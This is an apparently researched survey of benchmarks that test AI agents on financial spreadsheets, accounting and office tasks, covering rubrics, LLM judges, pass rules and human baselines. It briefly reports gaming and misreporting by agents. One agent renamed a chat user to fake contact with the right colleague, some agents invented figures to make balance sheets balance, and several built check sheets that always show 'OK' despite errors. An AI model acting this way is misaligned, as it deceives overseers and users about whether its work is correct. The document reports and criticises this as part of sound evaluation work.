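When only one person attempts each task, the human score depends heavily on who that person is. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems choose experiments, had at least two experts attempt each task and used the better result as the baseline, which is a higher standard than their average. If two experts score 70% and 84%, an agent that scores 80% beats their average of 77% but falls short of the 84% baseline.

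Motivation matters too, especially for work that takes days. *TasteVal* paid its experts to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before they started, whereas the FrontierFinance professionals worked for free. Volunteers have less reason to keep improving a forecast than an analyst whose manager will read it. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, has played down its own data on human success rates because participants had weak incentives on long tasks. The post argues that even this imperfect data is a better standard than a fixed success rate, since people also fail more often on longer tasks.

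Whether agents or people score higher can depend on how much time they have. In RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, agents scored higher than experts when both had two hours but lower when both had eight, as *K-Bench* (2026) notes. Krumdick and colleagues mention no time limit, and their professionals took 6.5 to 35 hours per task.

Those times are also a poor guide to how long the work normally takes. The professionals took 18.3 hours on average, compared with the 12.5 the benchmark's designers had estimated. Following an unfamiliar rubric slowed them down, but practice helped them build the lender models faster than expected. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its human times are probably too long because participants know less about the task than someone who does similar work every day.

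Even choosing fair tools is difficult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions and tools. FrontierFinance does this by banning plug-ins, but bankers work more slowly without their usual software. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), in which agents build other AI agents, instead let its human participants use Claude Code. This is closer to how many people now work, but it makes the baseline one for people with AI rather than people alone.

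Shared habits can also favour the professionals. If they learned financial modelling in the same way as the people who wrote the rubric, it may reward their customs and penalise a different but equally good workbook. FrontierFinance reduces this risk by giving everyone the rubric and stating many formatting rules in the request. The problem is worse when a rubric is based on the same human file it is used to grade. Wang and colleagues call a human win in that case "close to tautological", and for their own comparison they used rubrics based on other professionals' documents.

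Because the result depends on so many choices, *MBABench-2.0* reports no human baseline. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, developers should state how many people took part in their human baseline, what qualifications those people had, how they were recruited and the conditions they worked under, or explain why they have no human comparison. These details wouldn't make a small baseline more reliable, but they would help readers judge how much weight to give it.

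## MBABench: one rubric for financial models built from scratch

MBABench, by researchers at Columbia Business School and ESB Business School in Reutlingen, grades all its workbooks against one list of criteria, whereas BankerToolBench has a separate rubric for each of its 100 tasks. A single list can work because the conventions of good financial modelling are much the same whatever a workbook calculates.

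### Tasks from competitions and courses

The first version of MBABench appeared in May 2026, and Yen and colleagues have since added newer agents. The benchmark's 202 tasks come from two timed spreadsheet-building competitions, ModelOff and the Financial Modeling World Cup, and from Wall Street Prep's courses for bankers. An agent has two hours per task, about as long as competitors usually get.

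The rubric has 17 criteria in three groups:

- accuracy: starting values, final results, plus and minus signs, and whether the task is finished
- formulas: hardcoded values, readable logic, error handling, and ranges and references that still work after someone edits or copies them
- format: the structure of the sheets, number formats, colours, alignment and similar points

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compares the agent's workbook with a reference solution. For each criterion, it outputs a verdict and the location of any mistake.

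To test the judge, Yen and colleagues inserted errors into seven reference solutions, so they knew the right verdicts in advance and didn't need experts to agree on them. The judge caught 50 of the 54 errors. It missed two wrong colours and both errors in absolute references, which use dollar signs to fix a cell's address. For example, if an exchange rate is in cell B1, the formula =B5\*B1 becomes =B6\*B2 when copied one row down and no longer uses the rate. The formula =B5\*$B$1 would become =B6\*$B$1, which still refers to the rate.

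Inserted errors may be easier to spot than the ones agents make, so experts also graded 24 workbooks from three agents. The judge agreed with 92% of their 408 verdicts, and most disagreements were about format.

The judge also caught the two faults described earlier that a comparison of values would miss. It rejected the sum that used the wrong four quarters, even though the answers were "coincidentally unaffected". For example, if quarterly earnings are 20, 21, 20, 21 and 20, the first four and the last four both add up to 82. The judge also rejected the trading simulation with pasted results because it had no formulas.

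The top score on MBABench fell from 92.4 out of 100 on Easy tasks to 72.6 on Medium-Hard ones, and the benchmark had few harder tasks. The competitions and Wall Street Prep hold the rights to the tasks, so the researchers could publish only 38 of them. Because some solutions may be online, the researchers cut off internet access for the agents in Claude Code and Codex.

### 101 new tasks

*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, October 2026) introduced MBABench-2.0, a benchmark of 101 tasks that finance experts wrote from scratch. The tasks include valuing companies, preparing budgets, pricing bonds, and comparing renting a home with buying one. Unlike BankerToolBench and FrontierFinance, MBABench-2.0 does not cover mergers or leveraged buyouts.

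Each task is a workbook with instructions, assumptions and a sheet of questions with empty answer cells. The agent designs its own financial model and links each answer cell to the right result. Because the answers are always in known cells, a program can grade the numbers without restricting the model's layout.

Half of the tasks are Medium-Hard or Hard, and the longest would take someone with about three years of modelling experience an estimated 33 hours. The researchers estimated the times step by step when they wrote the tasks, but nobody timed a person doing the work. Such estimates can be very inaccurate; the professionals in FrontierFinance took almost 50% longer than its designers had expected.

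Because the tasks contain no client data or proprietary material, Poeltl and colleagues could publish all of them with their reference solutions. That makes the benchmark easy to check, but future models may be trained on the answers.

### A rubric with 129 criteria

The new rubric has 129 criteria, of which 93 apply to every task and 36 only to some. For example, a criterion on circular calculations applies only to workbooks that contain them. Before any agent attempts a task, its author decides which of the 36 apply, so each workbook is graded on 105 to 126 criteria.

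The criteria also have four levels of importance:

- ultra important: formulas contain no typed assumptions
- highly important: one labelled date drives the whole timeline
- important: columns are wide enough to show their contents
- not absolutely crucial: the cursor is at cell A1 on every sheet

A program checks 20 of the criteria, including whether the answers are right and whether the file has hidden sheets. The answers count as a single criterion, which fails if there is even one wrong, missing or typed-in number. The program ignores differences in form, such as 5% written as 0.05, and accepts a cost with the wrong sign, but it never accepts thousands in place of millions.

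An agentic judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol grades the other 109 criteria. It reads the workbook's values, formulas and stored settings, and can look up any part of the agent's file or the reference solution. It infers the sheets' appearance from the settings because it doesn't look at an image of them. One criterion requires the financial model to survive changes such as halved revenue. The judge doesn't change any inputs, so it assesses this by studying the formulas.

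Each of the rubric's 12 categories has a fixed share of the score, however many criteria it contains. Formatting has 36 criteria and 9.5% of the score, while accuracy has three criteria and 19%. Within a category, the four levels of importance have weights of 12, 5, 2 and 1. The criterion for correct answers is ultra important and the other two accuracy criteria are highly important, so it is worth:

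12 / (12 + 5 + 5) × 19% = 10.4%

An agent could therefore get every number wrong and lose only about ten points out of 100. The benchmark's main result is the pass rate, which requires correct answers.

### House standards

Professional guides to financial modelling leave many conventions open. For example, a modeller can show costs as negative numbers or as positive numbers that a formula subtracts, as long as they are consistent. Firms usually set these conventions in an internal guide, so the researchers wrote one and gave it to every agent.

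Under these house standards, costs are entered as negative numbers and amounts appear in millions of dollars with two decimals. Yellow marks unfinished work. Every workbook needs a linked contents page, a change log, and a sheet of checks with one summary flag on the cover. The agents never see the rubric itself, and the standards leave out "ordinary professional practice", which a new employee would be expected to know.

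### Testing the judge one criterion at a time

BankerToolBench has roughly 15,000 criteria, counting each task's rubric separately. That is too many to build a test for each one, so the paper reports the judge's accuracy over many criteria together.

A shared rubric makes it feasible to test each criterion separately. For each of the 109 criteria, Poeltl and colleagues took a reference solution, corrected it where necessary so that it clearly met the criterion, and made a second copy with one violation that was unambiguous but not obvious at a glance. The judge graded each of the 218 workbooks three times, which gave 327 verdicts on the clean copies and 327 on the faulty ones. It raised one false alarm and missed 11 violations.

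The way the test was done partly explains these strong results. The researchers used early runs to improve the judge's instructions and input data. Each criterion also had only one pair of examples, and the judge graded one criterion at a time, whereas in normal grading it works through about a hundred in one conversation.

The judge made more mistakes on agents' real work. Experts graded 12 workbooks from four agents, and the judge gave 1,152 verdicts on them:

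| | Test workbooks | Agents' workbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Met criteria marked as unmet (false alarms) | 0.31% | 1.82% |
| Unmet criteria marked as met (missed violations) | 3.4% | 11.1% |

Going by the rates for the agents' workbooks, there were about 220 violations. The judge missed about 25 of them and raised about 17 false alarms. With Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf raised false alarms on 6.8% of met criteria and missed 13.8% of violations. MBABench's judge raises far fewer false alarms but isn't much better at finding violations.

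The 1,152 verdicts cover only twelve workbooks, and errors on the same workbook tend to occur together, for example when the judge misunderstands how a sheet works. The verdicts are therefore weaker evidence than the same number spread over hundreds of workbooks.

To measure the judge's consistency, Poeltl and colleagues had it grade 90 workbooks three times each. It gave the same verdict all three times on 90.0% of criteria, and a workbook's score typically varied by about three points. The pass/fail result differed between two gradings of the same workbook only 1.5% of the time, partly because most workbooks fail.

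Because the judge and the top-ranked agent both use OpenAI models, the researchers checked for bias by regrading 303 workbooks with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as the judge. An agent with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led one with Fable 5.1 by 11.3 points under the OpenAI judge and 11.6 under the Anthropic judge, so neither judge seems biased towards its own company's model.

### Deriving the pass rule

A judge with a false-alarm rate of 1.82% makes about two false alarms on average in 109 verdicts on a perfect workbook. If a pass required meeting every criterion, a perfect workbook would pass only if the judge made no false alarms, which has a probability of 0.9818^109, or 13.5%.

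The pass rule therefore requires correct answers but tolerates a few violations at each level of importance. If the judge grades N criteria at a level and raises a false alarm on each with probability p, the probability of at most k false alarms is:

P = Σ C(N, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(N − j), for j from 0 to k

C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j criteria out of N. For the 11 ultra important criteria that the judge grades, the rule tolerates one violation, so the sum has two terms:

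0.9818^11 + 11 × 0.0182 × 0.9818^10 = 0.817 + 0.167 = 0.984

The other levels work the same way:

| Importance | Criteria graded by the judge | Violations tolerated | Chance that a perfect workbook stays within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra important | 11 | 1 | 98.4% |
| Highly important | 35 | 2 | 97.4% |
| Important | 46 | 3 | 99.0% |
| Not absolutely crucial | 17 | 2 | 99.7% |

A perfect workbook has to stay within all four limits, and the product of the four probabilities is 94.6%.

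This result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which is estimated from only about 17 false alarms. If the true rate were 3%, the result would be about 82%. The formula also assumes that false alarms are independent and equally likely for every criterion, but a judge may repeatedly raise them on the same few criteria.

A workbook can pass with up to eight violations if they are spread across the four levels, and the judge also misses some violations. Two ultra important violations should fail a workbook, but the judge misses at least one of them about 21% of the time (1 − 0.889²). Poeltl and colleagues therefore treat the pass rate as an upper bound on the share of acceptable workbooks.

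That is reasonable if "acceptable" means meeting the benchmark's standard, but a manager might have a lower one. A workbook fails if it has three highly important faults, which could be merged cells, missing freeze panes (which keep headings visible during scrolling) and inconsistent fonts. Many managers would accept a correct valuation with those faults and fix them in a few minutes.

### DayMonthYear: a daily model over ten years

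DayMonthYear, one of the Medium-Hard tasks, would take a person about nine hours. The agent must forecast a company's income statement, balance sheet and cash flow statement for each of 3,653 days, value the company from its monthly cash flows, and answer 130 questions. None of the steps is especially difficult, but the agent has to get all of them right over thousands of linked days.

Some of the difficulty comes from the calendar. A cost of $100 a day comes to $3,100 in January and $2,800 in February, so an agent that divides the yearly total by 12 gets both months wrong. Some costs average $100 a day but occur only from Monday to Friday, so they must be $140 each weekday to total $700 a week. Prices rise every 1 January, and the company distributes profits every 12 April.

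The valuation date is also easy to get wrong. Excel's function for discounting cash flows gives the company's value on 31 December 2026, but the task asks for the value on 20 July 2027. The agent has to increase the result to account for the 201 days in between. At a discount rate of 10%, skipping this step would make the value about 5% too low, which still looks plausible.

The hardest part is a circular calculation. The discount rate is the average return that shareholders and lenders require, weighted by how much of the company's value belongs to each. But the shareholders' weight depends on the valuation, which depends on the discount rate.

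For example, suppose a company produces $10 million a year forever and has $40 million of debt. Shareholders require 12% and lenders 5%, and there are no taxes. If the modeller first guesses that the shares are worth $60 million, the discount rate is 0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 5%, or 9.2%. The company is then worth 10 / 0.092, or $108.7 million, which leaves $68.7 million for shareholders after the debt. This doesn't match the guess, so the modeller calculates the discount rate again with $68.7 million:

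| Round | Value of the shares going in | Discount rate | Value of the shares coming out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60.0 million | 9.20% | $68.7 million |
| 2 | $68.7 million | 9.42% | $66.1 million |
| 3 | $66.1 million | 9.36% | $66.8 million |

After a few more rounds, the value settles at $66.7 million. An agent that stops after the first round reports $68.7 million, and the workbook shows no sign of the error.

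Only Fable 5.1 in Claude Cowork answered all 130 questions correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol in Excel had a cash balance off by about $47 million and got the circular calculation wrong. Kimi K3, in the researchers' own harness, replaced the daily model with 120 monthly periods.

Seven agents answered a question about share capital with the balance, 933.6 million, when it asked for the movement in cash flow, 26.4 million. Poeltl and colleagues count this as a misreading, but the wording may be part of the problem when so many agents make the same mistake, and one wrong answer fails the whole task.

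### Why the correct workbook failed

Fable 5.1's workbook violated two ultra important criteria, and the pass rule allows only one violation. Its dates and ten-year horizon were hardcoded, so starting a year later or adding two years would require rebuilding parts of it. The judge also found that the workbook would break if key inputs changed substantially.

The first fault is a fair reason to send the work back, because deals get postponed and forecasts get extended. Under the house standards, agents should build for foreseeable later use. Eleven of the 14 agents outside the researchers' own harness had the same fault on this task.

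The second verdict is less certain because the judge reached it without changing any inputs. A program could test this more directly by changing an input, recalculating the workbook and checking for errors or an unbalanced balance sheet. It would first have to find the right input cells in each agent's layout.

A client who needed the valuation only once, on that date, could have used the workbook as it was. The benchmark's "fail" therefore applies both to this workbook and to one with a wrong valuation.

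### Results

Poeltl and colleagues tested more than 20 agents, which combined eight models with four types of harness. The runs cost over $57,000. GPT-6 Astra in Codex had the highest pass rate, 16%, and many of the weaker agents passed no tasks. With 101 tasks and one attempt at each, the margin of error for the top score is about plus or minus seven points. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released successors to the strongest models in the test.

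Agents did much better when graded only on their numbers. Leading agents solved most of the Easy tasks. The best agent answered every question correctly on 59% of tasks rated Medium or harder and on 45% of Hard tasks. If the agents with the best pass rate and the best accuracy calculate about equally well, roughly three out of four correct workbooks fail because of how they are built or presented.

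Even the accuracy figures are strict, because an agent could get nearly all its answers right and still count as inaccurate. On a task with 130 questions, an agent that got each answer right 99% of the time, independently of the others, would answer all of them correctly only 27% of the time. The actual chance would be higher because real errors cluster, since one wrong cash balance makes many later answers wrong.

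An agent can have a high average score and still pass few tasks. Fable 5.1 in Claude Code averaged 90.1 out of 100 with its highest reasoning setting, but no agent passed more than 16% of the tasks. Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark*, which also tests building financial models, reports average accuracy instead of a strict pass rate. Fable 5.1 led it in October 2026 with 76.67%.

### Why the numbers were wrong

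Poeltl and colleagues looked for the main cause in every workbook with a wrong answer:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | paying a full month's salary every two weeks |
| Poor professional judgment | 28% | comparing a profit that includes other income with a budget that excludes it |
| Delivery or technical failure | 15% | leaving all the answer cells blank |
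| Faulty construction | 11% | modelling 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
| No check for plausibility | 2% | letting a product's share of customers rise above 100% |

In the last example, the estimated market was about 50 times too large. The low share for this cause doesn't mean that agents usually check whether their results are plausible, because a good check could also have caught many of the errors in the other rows, such as a salary bill that was double the correct amount.

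The causes of failure differ between strong and weak agents. For the 12 agents with Claude and GPT models, misreading and poor judgment explain 85% of the failures, and faults in building or delivering the workbook explain 13%. For the eight agents with Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen models, the shares are 52% and 47%. The stronger agents can mostly produce a complete, working file, but they still tend to solve a slightly different problem from the one requested.

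The agent might avoid some of these errors if it could ask whether "gross profit" included other income. But it would have to detect the ambiguity first, and in many of these cases it apparently didn't.

### Hard to reuse and hard to review

Agents generally got the basic structure right, even on hard tasks. They collected the assumptions in one place, linked formulas to them, and wrote a cover page explaining the workbook's purpose. This was a clear improvement on the first version, where pasted results were common.

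Many timelines were fixed at the length requested. In a loan model, Fable 5.1 filled exactly 1,008 columns and told users to copy the last one if they needed more. GPT-6 Astra in Codex solved this problem by preparing far more columns than the task needed and driving all of them from one start date, which made its work flexible but large. Its comparison of leasing and buying had about 122,000 formulas copied across 1,200 columns, most of them inactive.

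Harder tasks also led to formulas that a reviewer could barely follow. On one Hard task, Fable 5.1 got every answer right but used nested formulas across roughly 150,000 cells. In a model of how a company's cash is shared among its lenders and owners, it copied the whole calculation three times, once for each scenario. A single calculation with a switch between scenarios would be easier to check, and each correction would only have to be made once.

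Almost every agent included a legend explaining its font colours, but many then applied the colours inconsistently. In one workbook, the font changed from green to black partway along a row even though the formulas were of the same type. A reviewer who trusted the legend would waste time looking for a difference in the formulas.

### Checks that cannot fail

Nearly every agent added a sheet of checks with a summary flag, as the house standards require, but many of the checks were worthless. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked whether the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years. An average always falls within that range, so the check passes even if the forecast is absurd for the coming year.

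Other checks compared results only with figures from the same workbook. In a revenue forecast, GPT-6 Astra's "benchmark" was a second forecast it had made from the same data. Fable 5.1 did better in Claude Code and Claude Cowork, where it often compared results with outside ranges for margins or bond prices.

The summary flag could be wrong too. Grok 4.6 used this formula for a list of 24 checks:

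=IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30,"FAIL")=0,"OK","FAIL")

The formula counts the cells that contain the word "FAIL" and shows "OK" if there are none. It ignores checks that return an error such as #VALUE!, so it shows "OK" even if all 24 checks are broken. Counting the cells that contain "PASS" and requiring 24 of them would avoid the problem. The same mistake appeared in dozens of workbooks from several agents. In another workbook, Claude Opus 5's summary read "ALL CHECKS PASS" while the debt calculations contained visible errors.

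A false "OK" is worse than no check, because a busy manager may stop looking because of it. The checks also earn credit under the rubric, which has criteria for a check sheet and a summary flag. Other criteria cover errors and plausibility, but a judge that misses 11.1% of violations will sometimes reward an agent for a check that does nothing.

### Is the house style arbitrary?

A sceptic could object that many of the criteria are matters of taste. A valuation is no less correct if zeros appear as 0 instead of a dash, or if the text isn't in Arial 10, and another firm might require different formatting. If so, a low pass rate could mean only that agents don't share the habits of the four finance-trained people who worked on the benchmark.

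Poeltl and colleagues reply that the choice of convention matters less than having one. Public guides share the same principles, and a firm's own guide sets the remaining conventions. Since every agent receives the house standards, none has to guess which sign to use for costs. This also makes judging easier, because the judge only has to check a workbook against a stated rule, not decide whether another convention is acceptable.

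The reply works well for rules the agents were given in writing. Grok 4.6 routinely merged cells although the standards prohibit it, and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes left out the required glossary. A firm would correct an employee who ignored its guide like this, even if the rule were arbitrary.

But the house standards don't cover every convention in the rubric. For example, they don't mention that negative numbers must be in parentheses, which one criterion requires. The paper gives this as an example of a convention that public guides leave open. Fable 5.1 often used minus signs and lost credit for breaking a rule it had never received. The pass rule limits the effect, since it allows three violations at that level of importance.

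Overlapping criteria are a bigger problem. The rubric has separate criteria for blue inputs, black calculations and consistent use of colour, all highly important. A workbook with perfect numbers and formulas can fail just for mixing up the colours of inputs and calculations, because that can violate all three criteria and the limit is two violations. Counting related faults once would probably raise the pass rate, though the published results don't show by how much.

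It is also unclear how often a good professional would pass. The reference solutions can't be used to estimate this, because they were written to establish the right numbers and leave out much of the documentation and formatting. Poeltl and colleagues argue that the standard is attainable because a suitably edited reference solution can meet each criterion, and because agents already pass some tasks. But meeting each criterion in a separate workbook is easier than meeting more than a hundred in the same one. Grading even a few finished workbooks by experienced modellers under the same rule would help show whether 16% is far below what professionals would achieve or close to it.

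## Grading the steps: TheAgentCompany, AccountingBench and BigFinanceBench

A finished workbook keeps its formulas, so a grader can trace how the agent reached a result. Much office work leaves no such record. If an agent reports a company's adjusted profit as $320.4 million, the grader cannot tell whether the number came from the right filing, an unreliable website or the model's memory. If the number is wrong, the grader also cannot tell whether the agent guessed or found every input and made a mistake in the last subtraction.

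The result can even hide a trick by the agent. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that could not find the colleague it was supposed to question on the office chat, so it changed another user's name to that colleague's. A check that looked only for a message to someone with the right name would have passed.

Designers can set checkpoints that test the state of the work at intermediate stages, for example by checking whether the bank account reconciles at the end of March. Or they can apply criteria to the agent's trajectory, such as which filing it opened and what it calculated.

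### Checkpoints in a simulated company

TheAgentCompany simulates a software start-up, with working copies of the programs such a firm uses, including a code repository, shared files and office chat. Language models simulate the employees. The 175 tasks cover programming, project management, personnel and finance, and each has checkpoints worth different numbers of points.

In one task, the agent must set up JanusGraph, a database program. Short Python scripts test three checkpoints: whether the agent has copied the code, built the program and started a server. A checkpoint in a finance task is harder to test this way, because the agent must contact the right finance director to clear up ambiguous questions. In such cases, a language model judges the work against a rubric or a reference.

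The score gives half its weight to progress and half to finishing:

score = 0.5 × (points earned / total points) + 0.5 × (1 if every checkpoint is met, otherwise 0)

If a task has four checkpoints of equal value and the agent meets three, it scores 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5%. Meeting the fourth raises the score to 100%, so the first three are worth 12.5 points each and the last is worth 62.5. This weighting makes sense for a manager who needs a running server and has little use for a copy of the code, although the factor of 0.5 is arbitrary.

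The best agent that Xu and colleagues tested, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3%. Under the scoring formula, this means it earned about 48% of the points on average, but only about a quarter on tasks it didn't complete, so near misses were probably a minority of its failures. Many of the weaker models completed no finance or administrative tasks, although these look easier to most people than programming. Some agents stopped too soon. When a colleague told one agent to introduce itself to Chen Xinyi next, it ended the task instead.

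These results are now mainly of historical interest. Current agents would almost certainly do better, but few have published scores on TheAgentCompany. The benchmark also has no human baseline, because Xu and colleagues lacked the resources to collect one. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) reuses the simulated company to test agents with a much larger set of tools.

### A year of bookkeeping

An early mistake does more damage when each step starts from the result of the last. In July 2025, Penrose, a group of AI researchers in New York, released AccountingBench, in which agents keep the accounts of a real software company, using a year of its financial data. The agents close the books each month, which means recording the month's transactions in the right accounts and reconciling those accounts with outside records such as bank statements. Each new month starts from the previous month's closing balances.

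Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) reports that in Penrose's experiment, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of human accountants' after the first month. Later the difference exceeded 15%, or about half a million dollars. Adding one percentage point a month would have produced a difference of only 12% after a year, so the agents' work apparently got worse over time.

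Agents sometimes recorded transactions before they understood the source data, then struggled to correct them. Errors in the books confused the agents, and they gave up on fixing the mistakes, which led to more errors.

Suppose an agent records a customer's $20,000 payment as revenue twice in January. The cash balance is then $20,000 too high until someone corrects it. In March, the agent compares the account with the bank statement and sees the difference. It should delete the duplicate January entry, but it could also make the account reconcile by inventing a $20,000 expense. Cash and the year's profit would then be correct, but revenue and costs would each be $20,000 too high. Agents in FrontierFinance similarly invented amounts to make balance sheets balance. This would pass a checkpoint that only tests whether the accounts reconcile, so it is safer to compare each account with an accountant's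 figure, as AccountingBench does with balances.

A test that ended after one month would have made the agents look almost as accurate as the accountants. That is the best argument for AccountingBench's design, even though the benchmark covers only one company and the models tested are from mid-2025.

Mercor's newer benchmark, APEX-Accounting, has more companies, but each of its ten simulated companies is frozen at the end of a month, so an agent can carry an error through one close but not into the next month. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reports that Claude Fable 5 met 56.4% of the criteria on a typical attempt, ahead of Muse Spark 1.1 at 52.6%. According to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, the best models fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try.

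### Criteria for every step of a research question

*BigFinanceBench* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) grades the agent's whole trajectory against a rubric. The benchmark comes from Rogo, which sells AI tools to finance firms. It has 928 questions written by 52 finance professionals, and a second expert recalculated each answer. Most answers are very short, such as a percentage or an amount. The rubrics average 17 criteria, weighted from 1 to 10.

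In one question, the agent must forecast the annual value of business subscriptions at Udemy, which sells online courses. It must assume that existing customers' spending falls to 97% of its current level, the rate Udemy reports for large customers, and that new customers add $25 million. The table shows the rubric with the verdicts on two invented runs. One run uses 93%, Udemy's rate for all business customers, and the other has an error in the final percentage.

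| Criterion | Points | Wrong rate | Slip at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions are now worth $527.20 million | 1 | met | met |
| The rate for large customers is 97% | 3 | unmet | met |
| Retained value = current value × that rate | 2 | unmet | met |
| Retained value is $511.38 million | 5 | unmet | met |
| New customers add $25 million | 1 | met | met |
| Next year's value = retained value + new customers | 2 | met | met |
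| Next year's value is $536.38 million | 5 | unmet | met |
| The increase is $9.18 million | 3 | unmet | met |
| Growth is 1.74% | 10 | unmet | unmet |
| Score | 32 | 12.5% | 68.8% |

The criteria require exact values, so a run that makes an early error also loses points for the later values that depend on it. The run with the wrong rate loses 28 of 32 points for one mistake, although its arithmetic is correct. Rogo says that a model loses credit at the specific step where it failed, which is true of the slip at the end but not of the wrong rate.

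Wang and colleagues tested ten models, each with up to 50 steps per question. These are four of the results:

| Model | Rubric score | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 44.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.7% | 34.9% |

The low scores are partly by design, because a question qualified only if Rogo's own agent and at least one other leading system had failed it. Scores have since risen. AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks* reports that in early August 2026 the leading model scored 67.1% on the rubric and 53.4% on final answers.

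### Right answers and faulty work

Across the ten models, the rubric score was on average 16 percentage points higher than the share of right answers, so agents did a good deal of correct work on questions they got wrong. The gap doesn't show how often agents reached a right answer through faulty work, and Wang and colleagues don't publish counts of how often either happened.

If every right answer had earned full marks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's wrong answers would have averaged 9% of the points, compared with 23% for Gemini 3 Flash. More likely, some of Pro's right answers lacked visible steps. Rogo thinks so too, and says Pro often gives confident answers without completing the process. But the trajectory leaves out a model's private reasoning, so any step the model works out there also counts as missing.

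Rogo credits Flash with working more methodically. That may be generous, because in 34% of its runs Flash used up its 50 steps without submitting an answer. Part of its rubric score comes from research in those unfinished runs.

The criteria also help to locate the failures. Agents seem weakest at calculation partly because a wrong input makes the calculated values wrong too. Wang and colleagues therefore looked only at runs that had met every criterion on finding data and defining the method. In these runs, nine of the ten models earned between 84% and 88% of the calculation points. Opus 4.7 had 440 such runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 181. These runs probably include many of the easier questions, but the pattern suggests that agents differ mainly in finding and defining the right inputs.

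The scores depend on two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, whose verdicts are averaged. They agreed almost perfectly on whether a final answer was right, with a kappa of at least 0.95 for every model, but agreed less about the steps. Opus gave GPT-5.5 a rubric score 5.3 points higher than Gemini did, enough to move it from third place to first. Wang and colleagues checked samples by hand but report no rate of agreement with experts. The grading of steps, which sets this benchmark apart, is therefore its least validated part. In BankerVerifierBench, a judge that read only the trajectory was wrong on 11.1% of criteria.

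### What Finance Agent's accuracy measures

Vals AI's *Finance Agent* also asks research questions about company filings. Claude Fable 5.2 led version 2.1 in November 2026 with an accuracy of 69.47%, and the next seven models were within 2.4 points of it. Vals AI has published the grading rules for version 2. If version 2.1 is graded the same way, this accuracy is not the share of questions answered correctly, and it is not comparable with BigFinanceBench's rubric score.

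In version 2, each question has weighted checks on the agent's response, some of which are "dealbreakers". An agent gets zero for the question if it fails any dealbreaker, and otherwise gets the weighted average of its checks. Suppose the key figure is a dealbreaker with a weight of 6 and two details have weights of 2 each. An agent with the right figure and one detail scores 80%, while an agent with both details and the wrong figure scores zero. Accuracy is the average of these scores over 450 private questions, with three runs each and three language models as judges.

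Results were lower when an agent had to pass every check. The leader on version 2 scored 65.40% for accuracy, while Vals AI gives the best result for perfect answers as 50.88% in one place and 55.79% in another. Scores also varied by question type, from 84.8% for the best model on earnings analysis to 34.5% on financial modelling.

The hypothetical Udemy run with an error at the end would probably score zero under these rules, because the growth rate would be an obvious dealbreaker. But an agent that remembered the right figures and wrote a tidy derivation around them could get full marks without opening the filing, because the checks apply only to the response.

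### Does step grading punish other valid routes?

A rubric written from one expert's solution may penalise an agent that solves the problem differently. For example, one analyst might calculate a company's revenue for the last twelve months by adding the last four quarters. Another might take last year's revenue, add this year's revenue to date and subtract revenue for the same part of last year. If those figures are 400, 330 and 290, both methods give 440. The second analyst would still fail a criterion that required all four quarterly figures.

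TheAgentCompany mostly avoids this by testing the state of the work. Its programs check that the server is running, whatever commands the agent used to start it. But some also check the agent's browsing history or the order of its actions, which could penalise an unexpected route. AccountingBench compares balances, so the order in which an agent records a month's transactions doesn't matter, but an agent could still lose accuracy for a defensible choice of account. MBABench-2.0 is similar in how it asks about intermediate results in a workbook.

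The problem is greatest for BigFinanceBench, because it grades the trajectory. Its rubrics had to follow the rule of thumb that a step belongs only if at least 95 of 100 finance experts would include it in a perfect answer, whichever legitimate method they used. Agents also lose no points for detours. Opus 4.7 earned all 32 points on the Udemy question in a run where it failed to download two pages before it found the press release in an SEC filing.

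Nobody tested the 95-of-100 rule, though, and some published criteria seem to break it. One question is whether Dayforce, a software company, leaves the cost of developing software out of its adjusted profit. The rubric gives 2 of 91 points for concluding that "further searching has to be done". An analyst who opened the right filing first would have no reason to conclude that.

The Udemy rubric has a larger problem of this kind. Existing customers spend $15.82 million less, a 3% drop, and new ones add $25 million. The net increase of $9.18 million, divided by $527.20 million, gives growth of 1.74%. This calculation is valid and easy to follow, but it never produces the retained value or next year's total, so a strict judge could withhold 14 of the 32 points. The resulting score of 56% would be lower than that of the run that got the final answer wrong.

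The benchmark's reviewers have already recalculated every answer independently. Grading their calculations with the same rubrics would show how often a competent analyst loses points for using a different method.

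## How criteria become a pass or a fail, and why results differ

Graders judge the finished file or the steps behind it on each criterion, and the benchmark's designers must decide how many criteria a deliverable can miss and still pass. In MBABench-2.0, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code averaged 90.1 points out of 100 but passed only 7.9% of tasks.

### The arithmetic of strict passing

Suppose a rubric has 100 criteria and an agent meets each one with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance of meeting all 100 is that probability multiplied by itself 100 times:

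| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all 100 | Chance of meeting at least 95 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 62% |
| 99% | 37% | 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 90% | almost 100% |

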